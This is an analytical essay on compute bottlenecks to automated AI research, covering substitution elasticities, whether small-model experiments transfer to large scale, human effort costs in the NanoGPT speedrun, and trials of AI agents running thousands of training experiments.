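Davidson accepted that history counts against a low σ if compute itself is the input, but he argued that the case for a limit still holds if the input is near-frontier experiments. Their number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude, because the largest training runs grew at least as fast as laboratories' total compute. If that number stayed constant while effective labour grew tenfold, then with a ρ of −0.4, 1% more labour would still add 0.28% to effort. Experiments would be scarce but not the only thing that mattered, which is roughly how AI researchers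 describe their situation.

Davidson doubts this version too. He believes the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. One commenter replied that a single company could have kept its own number steady by growing its research budget along with its largest runs. The data from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are too recent to settle the point.

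A thought experiment in the later discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* supposes that laboratories had today's compute but could run no experiment larger than AlexNet. They could run an enormous number of experiments, but one participant thought extra compute would soon stop helping because there wouldn't be enough people to plan them all. Another suggested that computers could search a huge range of designs automatically, much as evolution does. AI agents that plan their own experiments make this kind of search more realistic than it was, since they can do some of the planning as well as run the experiments. The usefulness of the results would depend on how much experiments of that size can show about large models.

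The two sides still expect very different outcomes. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an intelligence explosion limited to software could improve efficiency even tenfold before a shortage of compute stopped it. Davidson and Thomas Houlden predict an improvement of at least several orders of magnitude in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

### When better methods make experiments cheaper

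So far, the formula has described a single moment, with compute fixed. Over time, better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same computers. An alternative model therefore puts the inputs back into the idea production function of Charles Jones and lets algorithmic efficiency, A, multiply each of them. Compute counts as A^a·K and AI labour as A^b·L, where a and b measure how much better methods stretch each input. In the Cobb–Douglas case, with K and L fixed, the rate of progress is proportional to:

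A^(λ·[γ·a + (1 − γ)·b] − β)

Progress accelerates if this exponent is above zero. Suppose better methods make AI researchers cheaper to run but don't affect experiments, so b is 1 and a is 0. Acceleration then requires r, the ratio λ/β, to exceed 1/(1 − γ). If compute has two thirds of the weight, r must be above 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates for AI.

If better methods increase the effective amount of both inputs equally, so that a and b are both 1, an r above 1 is enough. σ then drops out of the condition because both inputs grow at the same rate. Compute limits progress much less in this version, even if thinking can't replace experiments at all.

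More efficient training methods don't let a laboratory run more near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that such methods get more out of both research compute and final training runs, so the ratio between the two stays the same. The laboratory gains experiments only if it stops increasing the capability of its largest models. It could do that for a while and keep reducing the compute needed for the same capability, but it would give up the larger models it presumably wants to build.

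The model also shows that algorithmic progress can increase experiment volume as well as result from it. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments that reach a given quality.

### Which research tasks still need people

Extra thinking can also run into limits unrelated to experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function, so neither input caps the gains from the other. Within labour, however, it assumes that no research task can replace another. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly, total labour speeds up only by a factor of 1/(1 − f), or tenfold when f is 90%.

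*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows some substitution between tasks, with a σ of 0.61. If f is the share of tasks AI can do, the limit on research output is then 1/(1 − f)^(1/(1−σ)) times the human-only level. That is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%, though reaching the limit would require unlimited AI labour. If AI can write and run experiments but people must still choose which results to build on, experiment volume can grow far more than research output.

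Tadepalli uses this model to separate two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A lasting acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. The tasks left to humans limit the pace of research if capability stops improving. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

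Each kind of progress has its own return to research effort, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Nearly half the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

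The model uses compute only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli states that it omits experimental compute, which could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. If experiments were added with two thirds of the weight in a Cobb–Douglas combination, and the compute each one needed did not fall as methods improved, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36, well below the level needed for acceleration. It would stay at 1.07 if the compute needed per experiment fell as quickly as the compute needed for AI labour.

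## Whether results from small, cheap experiments hold at large scale

A laboratory with a fixed number of computers can run more experiments by making each one smaller. Developers usually increase a model's parameters and its training text together, so the computation needed for a run grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run of a model with 1 billion parameters uses as much computation as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

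As in drug screening, running more small experiments is useful only if their results predict what happens at large scale. A gain in a small model may shrink, disappear or reverse in a larger one. Some methods that appear to hurt a small model would help a large one.

### How much past progress appears in small models

Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain in small models. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

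Most components made little difference. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from normalising values (rescaling them to keep training stable) before each block of the network instead of after it. A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule mattered by less than 5%. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design that reads text one word at a time. All the changes together saved 7.9×, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×. A laboratory that tests changes one by one and multiplies the results can therefore overestimate its progress. Adding published estimates for methods the researchers couldn't test raises the total only to about 76×.

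Experiments at different scales accounted for most of the missing progress. In models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a compute saving of 352× for the switch to transformers.

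Another 3.7× comes from correcting how developers used their compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Later studies traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small models in OpenAI's experiments, so developers had followed a small-scale result that failed at large scale.

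Changes that help equally at every size contribute a further 2.6×, bringing the total to 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The components that researchers added to the transformer after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, so small runs can measure such gains.

The reconstruction itself extrapolates from small runs to ones tens of thousands of times larger, so the size of the total gain is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860× if the difference between the slopes of the LSTM and transformer curves were 25% larger or smaller. Across that range, most of the gain still comes from the two scale-dependent changes.

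Scale-dependent methods can also delay the benefit of research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only up to a limit set by its training compute. A laboratory could then discover much better methods and gain nothing from them until it had more training compute.

### Discovering a method and confirming it

Researchers discovered many successful methods with little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. A limit set at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips.

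Nine of the 36 changes used negligible computation. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so developers didn't need to train a model to check that its quality held up. Such changes carry little risk of failing to transfer to large scale, although testing them can require many chips at once.

Among the rest, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold. Published experiments were therefore shrinking relative to the largest models, which is hard to reconcile with the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model if what matters is the compute used for discovery. But Barnett's figures cover only methods that succeeded, and they mostly leave out later work to confirm those methods at larger scales, which can take much more compute than discovering them.

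Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which give most of their benefit in large models. They tested several of each in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied training efficiency, so a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

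| Change | Type | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have rejected both compute-dependent methods and overestimated the other two, whose gains shrank as the model roughly doubled in size. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, long before training would normally end. The figures for sparse attention also conflict. It reached a lower prediction error than the baseline in the larger model, which should give a value above 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition.

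### Do rankings hold as models grow?

Earlier researchers had concluded that results from models below about 100 million parameters did not reliably predict results from larger ones. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of this to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When two methods are compared in a tiny model, one can easily come out ahead because it happened to get better settings.

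Researchers used models of 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the error of models with up to 268 million. They found no usable pattern with 4 or 16 configurations per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 256 runs take less than half a per cent of the compute of a single billion-parameter run, but at 34 million they take a quarter. A reliable small experiment may therefore consist of hundreds of runs.

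Lourie and colleagues then revisited the choice between normalising before and after each block, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their experiments used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model, and correctly indicated that normalising before is better. Most of that compute went on checking the result at 134 million parameters. However, the researchers already knew the right answer, and one way of extending their curves predicted that normalising after would become better at sizes they hadn't tested. They advise against choosing methods by long extrapolation alone, and they limit their conclusions to changes in the model, because changing the training data can break the link between prediction error and useful abilities.

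Tests of data choices have given mixed results. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a formula to results from 512 mixtures of training text, each tried on a model with 1 million parameters, and used it to rank 64 mixtures for models with 1 billion. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.975. That is very high for a thousandfold difference in model size, but a correlation over all 64 mixtures doesn't guarantee that the formula can separate the best few.

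But a ranking of training choices can also reverse when a model only doubles in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares how many times to repeat a limited set of text during training. For text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower error than 24 at 35 million parameters, but 24 were clearly better at 80 million. This may be because larger models memorise repeated text more easily.

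### Muon, an improvement that transferred

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it makes more than 30% better use of training data. Muon began in a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible, and its developers didn't know at first whether it would work above 20 billion parameters.

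Muon also worked at large scale. The Chinese company Moonshot has used it to train a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times the size of the contest model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the other large models trained with it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AdamW at NVIDIA on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower prediction error and held up better when each step used more text, although the largest model scored higher in mathematics with AdamW (84.0 against 80.8).

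Newer optimizers still beat AdamW at larger scale, but by less. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives. They found that the speed-up from Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion, which reduced the compute saving from about 29% to 9%. They also attribute some researchers' earlier claims of 2× speed-ups to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. In one widely used recipe, correcting AdamW's learning rate alone made training twice as fast.

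Large models also created problems that could not have appeared in the contest. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot benefited from software that happened to store parameters in a convenient layout and from a network made mostly of small matrices. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) states that values inside the attention component can grow without limit in trillion-parameter models, and that MuonClip, a modified version of Muon, prevents this.

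Even at a small scale, the ranking of methods can depend on what researchers measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon outperformed AdamW in every main comparison that gave both optimizers the same data. But AdamW did better on language models when the two were compared by training time, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own calculations.

### SOAP, a method that failed at 8 billion parameters

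SOAP, another optimizer, uses recent gradients (the directions in which each parameter should move to reduce the error) to set a coordinate system for its adjustments. To save computation, the standard code updated the coordinate system only about every ten steps, and left the newest gradient out of each update. Khona and colleagues found that this caused sudden jumps in the error of a 621-million-parameter model, but training recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training broke down and the result was much worse than with AdamW.

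Updating the coordinate system at every step and including the newest gradient fixed the problem, and SOAP then performed about as well as Muon. A lab that looked only at the final result of the smaller run would have adopted code that ruined its larger model. Giving up on SOAP after the larger run would also have been a mistake, because the method itself worked.

### One budget, 100 large runs or 10,000 small ones

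Suppose a laboratory has the budget for either 100 large runs or 10,000 small ones on models about a tenth of the size. Each run tests one idea, and 2% of ideas beat the baseline in either kind of run. The laboratory must then use the same budget to confirm each winner in a model close to full size. Assume 80% of the winners from large runs pass this test.

If confirmation used none of the budget, the large runs would produce 2 winners, of which 1.6 would pass on average. The small runs would produce 200, so they would yield more confirmed winners even if only 1% passed. But if confirming a winner uses as much of the budget as 10 large runs, confirming all 200 would take 20 times the budget. The laboratory therefore has to test fewer ideas to leave some of the budget for confirmation.

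Let c be the compute needed to confirm one winner, measured in large runs. The budget is then enough to test 100/(1 + 0.02c) ideas with large runs or 100/(0.01 + 0.02c) with small ones.

| Cost of confirming a winner, in large runs | Ideas tested with large runs | Ideas tested with small runs | Share of small-run winners that must pass for small runs to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
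| 1 | 98 | 3,333 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 83 | 476 | 14% |
| 50 | 50 | 99 | 40% |

If 30% of small-run winners pass confirmation and each confirmation takes as much compute as 10 large runs, small runs yield 2.9 improvements and large runs yield 1.3. If each confirmation takes as much compute as 50 large runs, small runs yield 0.6 and large runs yield 0.8. Large runs start to yield more when a confirmation takes as much compute as about 29 of them. The 50-run case is realistic, because Hugging Face's tests for SmolLM3 each used about one seven-hundredth of the final run's compute, so a confirmation using 7% of the final run's compute would equal about 50 tests. If gains from small runs also turned out half as large in the final model, the required shares in the table would double.

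An intermediate test improves on both plans. Each small-run winner gets one large run, and only those that win again go on to confirmation. The pass rate stays at 30% and the confirmation cost at 50. If every real improvement passes the large run and 80% of the ideas that pass it are real, the budget covers about 247 ideas and yields about 1.5 improvements, nearly twice as many as large runs alone.

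This approach still misses ideas that look bad in small models but work at full size. In the example, 1.6% of all ideas work at full size, but the small runs identify only 0.6%, so they reject five of every eight ideas that would have worked. To find these ideas, a laboratory has to test some at large scale despite poor results in small runs.

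## The NanoGPT speedrun and what each further gain has cost people

The NanoGPT speedrun, which produced the Muon optimizer, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Nobody has to predict how a result will carry over to a larger model, because the small model is itself the target. Every successful entry comes with public code, timings and discussion, which is more detail than AI companies usually publish about their own experiments. Researchers can therefore estimate how much human work each gain took, and whether later gains took more.

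### Rules and records

Entrants train a language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its prediction error, or loss, falls to 3.28 on held-out web text. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached about that loss in 45 minutes and became the baseline. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's guide from February 2025, entrants may change almost anything except the stream of text the model learns from. Because loss varies randomly between runs, entrants must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target.

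Speed also varies between machines, so entrants rerun the old record's code alongside their own. In one example from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the entrant's machine the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code 86.22. The maintainer checked the 0.52-second difference and subtracted it from the official time.

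A change that improves quality can also save time, because the model then needs less training. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by a student team at Yale, describes one such record. Dropping 30 of 1,440 training steps saved about 1.6 seconds but left the loss slightly above the target. The students added a small adjustable correction to the attention component, which lowered the loss enough to meet the target with fewer steps. The correction itself takes computing time, so the net saving was about 0.6 seconds.

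| Date | Record time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon (record 3) |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A faster library for attention (record 12) |
| January 2025 | 3.1 minutes | Lower-precision arithmetic in the output layer, among others (record 19) |
| October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | Many small changes |
| April 2026 | about 82 seconds | Many small changes (record 82) |

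Nearly all of this speed-up is algorithmic progress, meaning that training needs less computation. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an analysis of the contest, estimates that better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the speed-up. The contest can't measure gains from better training data because the text is fixed. Some of the tricks probably work only on models of this size.

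### How METR estimated the human effort

In July 2026, METR published an estimate of the hours people spent on the 82 records set by April. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them, and asked for details of six. The last column below shows the hours divided by the percentage gain.

| Record | Change | Time saved | Hours spent | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mixing a little of the previous token into each token | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
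| 38 | A more accurate calculation inside Muon | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | A different rule for shrinking parameters | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | Changing the amount of text per step during training | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | A reworked older idea with a three-phase schedule | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | Attention heads that work in pairs | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

For the other records, METR used an AI model to estimate, from the code changes, discussions and timing logs, how long an experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or about 10 hours per 1% gain. On the six records with reported hours, the model's total was 37% too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1% gain, or $2,400 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

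The correction factor was calibrated on only six records, so its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. This uncertainty alone would put the cost of a 1% gain between about $1,600 and $3,900. The judge's estimates also separated hard records from easy ones poorly. For record 46, the estimate was about 7 hours, but the contributor reported 40, much of it spent reading and running experiments that left little trace in the code.

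METR's corrected total for the speedrun is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The cost of a 1% gain rose sharply at record 19, from about $200 to $2,500. Both figures are consistent with METR's spending estimates. The later records cut training time by 57%. A 1% gain multiplies the time by 0.99, so this cut amounts to ln 0.43 / ln 0.99, or about 84 such gains. At $2,500 each, they would cost $210,000, close to the $200,000 that METR estimates for that stretch. The earlier drop from 45 minutes to 3.14 amounts to about 265 gains of 1%, which at $200 each would cost $53,000, close to METR's estimate of about $50,000 spent by record 19.

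### A flat cost over a doubling of speed

After the bend, the average percentage gain per record and the estimated hours per record both held steady, although METR had expected gains to take more hours. METR uses the idea production function with λ set to 1, which makes the hours needed for a 1% gain proportional to A^β, where A is efficiency. Training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5, so A doubled. The hours needed for a 1% gain stayed the same, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0.

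If β were zero, every halving of the training time would cost about $170,000. With a β of 0.48, the value estimated for the chess program Stockfish, each halving would cost about 40% more than the one before, and the fifth would cost nearly four times as much as the first. But over the single doubling that METR observed, the two cases differ by only 40%, which is hard to detect with effort estimates this rough.

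The two contributors' accounts suggest that gains may have become harder to find. Although their tools and intuition improved, fewer ideas remained, and neither found new gains faster with experience. A 40% rise in a contributor's productivity over the period would completely hide a β of 0.48. The flat effort per gain is still the relevant figure for someone planning the next one, provided that contributors can keep improving as fast as the ideas run out.

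The record times at first seem to contradict a constant gain per record. On a log-log plot against record number, they follow a line with a slope of about −0.80 up to around record 12 and −0.53 after it, so each record tends to save a smaller percentage than the last. A slope of −0.53 implies a gain of about 2.7% at record 20 but only 0.7% at record 80. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* describes a similar pattern in video-game world records.

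*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the successive times, with record 46 at 132.2 seconds. The next 36 records cut that time by 38%, more than the roughly 26% expected if the line had continued. That is 1.3% per record, compared with about 1.4% between records 19 and 46. Gains per record therefore slowed early, and METR's finding of a steady pace since then holds up.

Progress over calendar time was much less regular. The record sat near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, and some observers concluded that the contest was close to its limit. It then fell by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by the person responsible for most of that drop, who had been studying language models outside work hours for six months. The record probably stalled more because few people were trying to beat it than because there were few improvements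 left to find.

METR doubted that the cost of each 1% gain would stay stable over a wider range, and it soon fell, although theory predicts that it should rise. By June 2026 an AI-driven entry had lowered the record to 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected by Backlist (2026). In October, Brunborg cut it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a single idea, giving the model looked-up hints based on n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). This saved 83%, while no record between the bend and April had saved more than 8%. At $2,500 per 1%, the same gain would have cost about $440,000, more than METR's estimate for the contest's first two years.

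One jump of that size changes the average return for the whole contest, as search theory predicts when the value of ideas has a thick-tailed distribution. METR's 84 small steps did not indicate that it was coming. The jump might not help a laboratory much, because looking up word sequences probably helps most when a model is too small to have memorised them.

### Borrowed ideas and invented ones

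The bend at record 19 coincides with a change in where ideas came from. In April 2026, METR used an AI coding tool to help classify the 77 records set by then as imported from a paper or library, adapted from existing work, or invented in the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31×, and imports account for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

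Many imports took little work. One early record consisted of upgrading PyTorch, which cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which turns the early records into tasks for AI agents. Record 12 cut the time by 30% by adopting a newly released attention library. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

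METR's AI judge estimated that a 1% gain took about 2 hours for imported changes and eight times as long for invented ones. Part of that gap comes from METR's instructions, which gave the judge information on each record's origin and told it that invented techniques need more exploration than imported ones. The hours that contributors reported show no such gap. Records 38, 43 and 46, which METR says were inspired by outside literature, took about 17 hours per 1% together, compared with 13 for the other three records with reported hours. Six records are too few to be conclusive, and all of them date from after the bend, when the easiest imports had already been used.

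Imported methods also look cheap because the $200 price before record 19 covers finding a method and fitting it into the code, but not the research others did to develop it. If we ignore that research cost and compare the midpoints of the two stretches, the cost of a 1% gain rose 12.5-fold while efficiency rose nearly sixfold, which would imply a β of about 1.4. That β is too high if early gains cost far more than $200 once upstream research is included. The price after the bend is more relevant for a laboratory that has already adopted the useful published methods.

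### Failed ideas and cheap runs

Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours examining the model and following dead ends before finding the idea behind record 34, then 3 to 5 hours tuning it. Record 58 came from three days of work on about 30 ideas, one of which worked. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas and also found one that worked. They dropped about a third after a single run and tested most of the others with eight runs each. These success rates of 3 to 4% per idea are close to the rate for Karpathy's agent, although a person may need many runs to try one idea.

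Computing cost much less than labour. Each contributor used about $3,000 to $4,000 of computing across all their records, and did most of their testing on a single chip. For the contributor with 18 records, that is about $170 per record. The six records covered in the interviews took an average of 24 hours of labour each, or $3,600. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a 2024 price of $3.44 an hour for an H100. At that price, a two-minute run on eight chips costs about 90 cents, so $170 would pay for roughly 180 runs, ignoring start-up time and free computing.

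One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If so, ten times as many chips would have helped contributors little. But experiments can also produce ideas. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* advises entrants to test any plausible idea at once, because they learn most from working out why it failed or succeeded. If that is right, progress can go only as fast as a person can interpret a result and think of the next test.

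The Yale students' failures suggest one reason good ideas became scarce. Most of their failed changes replaced or retuned a part that others had spent months refining, so even a sound alternative usually performed worse. The correction that worked was an addition, so it only had to improve on a run without it.

These findings apply to a contest where a full test takes two minutes. A laboratory that has to test ideas near full scale is much more likely to be limited by computing power.

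### Effort that left no record

METR's estimates start from successful entries, so they leave out everyone who tried but never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that 10 of the 38 record-setters account for 90% of the speed-up, which suggests that a small group did most of the work, but that count also excludes people whose every attempt failed.

METR's estimates leave out a lot of work, even by the most productive contributors. The contributor with 18 records also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. That is about 28 more hours per record, enough to more than double the average from the interviews. METR also leaves out upstream research and acknowledges that its $2,500 figure is probably too low.

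Counting the missing hours would raise the estimated effort behind each gain, but it would change β only if the missing share changed over time. There are two reasons to think it did. As the contest became better known, it probably attracted more people whose attempts failed, so the total effort behind each record may have risen while the successful entrant's hours stayed flat. AI tools also improved, and the Yale students used them to look for ideas. The time this saved contributors could have offset a real increase in difficulty. Both effects would make β look lower than it is.

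## AI agents that run thousands of experiments

Since 2025, several groups have let AI agents work for days or weeks on AI research problems, with software scoring each result. The agents log every run, so researchers can compare each gain with all the experiments behind it. Estimates of human effort leave out most failed attempts, so these trials test the value of experiment volume more directly than the historical evidence does.

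### Autoresearch and its copies

Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments using a program called autoresearch. The agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts unseen text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that the adjustments "stack up" and that he had not found them by hand. Many were small, such as new constants for the AdamW optimizer. Autoresearch has also kept changes to the random seed, which sets a run's chance variation, so some of the gains it keeps come from luck rather than a better method.

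The agent's improvements went into Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a project for training small models cheaply. Its guide lists the time needed to match GPT-2 on eight H100 chips. The record was 2.02 hours on 4 March 2026, so the first round's saving of 11% brings it to about 1.8 hours. A second round cut it to 1.65 hours, after Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. The two rounds together saved 18%. Just before them, people had saved 27% by switching to a different data set alone.

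*Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment at the software company Red Hat, where a 24-hour run lowered the model's prediction error by 2.3%. The website VibeCodeHQ gives counts for two smaller runs by Karpathy.

| Run | Experiments | Changes kept | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, one chip | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| Red Hat, 24 hours | 198 | 29 | 15% |
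| Karpathy, eight chips | 276 | 29 | 11% |
| Karpathy, two days | about 700 | about 20 | 3% |

The hit rate falls as the number of experiments rises, as it would if good ideas were running out. But the runs used different models and hardware, and autoresearch keeps a change if it improves the score once. Together, the 20 changes from the longest run also sped up a larger, though still small, model, which is a harder test.

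SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs across many computers, tested volume more directly by giving an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments and improved its score by 2.87%. The run cost about $300 for the GPUs and $9 for the AI model. According to SkyPilot, the agent ran about 90 experiments an hour, compared with 10 for an agent with one GPU, and reached the best score nine times faster.

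Speed and experiment volume therefore rose by the same factor, which would put λ close to 1. The evidence is weak because it comes from one comparison by a company promoting its own software. Replaying the parallel agent's experiments one at a time would also produce a ninefold difference.

Comparing this run with Red Hat's suggests that good ideas run out quickly. 4.6 times as many experiments produced only 1.25 times the total gain, which implies an elasticity of about 0.15 if the two runs were otherwise alike. The two results are compatible, because extra GPUs may get an agent to a given score much sooner without helping it improve much further.

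### Ten thousand runs on the speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes a much larger trial. The company, which trains models and builds research tools, let two agents use its idle computers for two weeks. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and lets entrants change only the optimizer, the starting values and related settings.

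The agents completed about 10,000 runs using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 got the model to the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

| Session | Fewest steps, Opus 4.7 | Fewest steps, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,100 | 3,205 |
| New ideas only | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The best result improved by 63 steps in the second session and by 107 in the third, so the gains didn't shrink steadily. But by the third session people had overtaken the agents, whose final designs relied heavily on methods those people had published. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

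The session restricted to new ideas supports this conclusion. Each idea had to pass a novelty check before the agents could test it, and none beat the baseline. This shows that most of the value of the 10,000 runs came from developing existing ideas, though one session can't rule out that agents are capable of invention.

The agents also wasted many experiments. They often tried a new optimizer without readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, then rejected it because it performed badly. They dropped SOAP this way in the first session, yet both record designs from the third session include a version of it. GPT-5.5 sometimes spent hours on the same few settings and stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, when the result could still have changed.

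Both agents tended to add components and tested removals in only about 5% of runs. In the final Opus design, a thorough round of removals and retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of its 60-step lead over the human record.

People intervened about 100 times during the trial, mostly to check on progress, but also to enforce the rules or redirect an agent that had focused too narrowly. Opus 4.7 repeatedly stopped to ask for instructions and sat idle for about 22 hours in the first session. One restart happened to lead the agent to look up recent contest entries and find a useful new method.

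### The same task for 18 models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a follow-up from August 2026, with 153 agent sessions across 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and started from a design that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human entry needed 2,600. To set a record, an agent had to train its design eight times and reach an average error slightly below the official target, so that an agent would succeed by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts.

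The table uses figures from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The columns there are unlabeled, but one appears to count experiments. For eight of the models, the table shows the best session with such a count. The gap is the 690 steps between the starting design and the human record. Kimi K3 closed more of the gap (52%) in a session with different agent software, but that session has no experiment count.

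| Model | Experiments | Share of gap closed | Steps saved in first 24 hours | Steps saved later | Later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 82% | 280 | 284 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 54% | 245 | 125 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 713 | 46% | 155 | 161 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 427 | 39% | 110 | 162 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 36% | 130 | 118 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 509 | 34% | 190 | 42 | 2.4 |
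| Claude Sonnet 5 | 213 | 27% | 170 | 15 | 1.0 |
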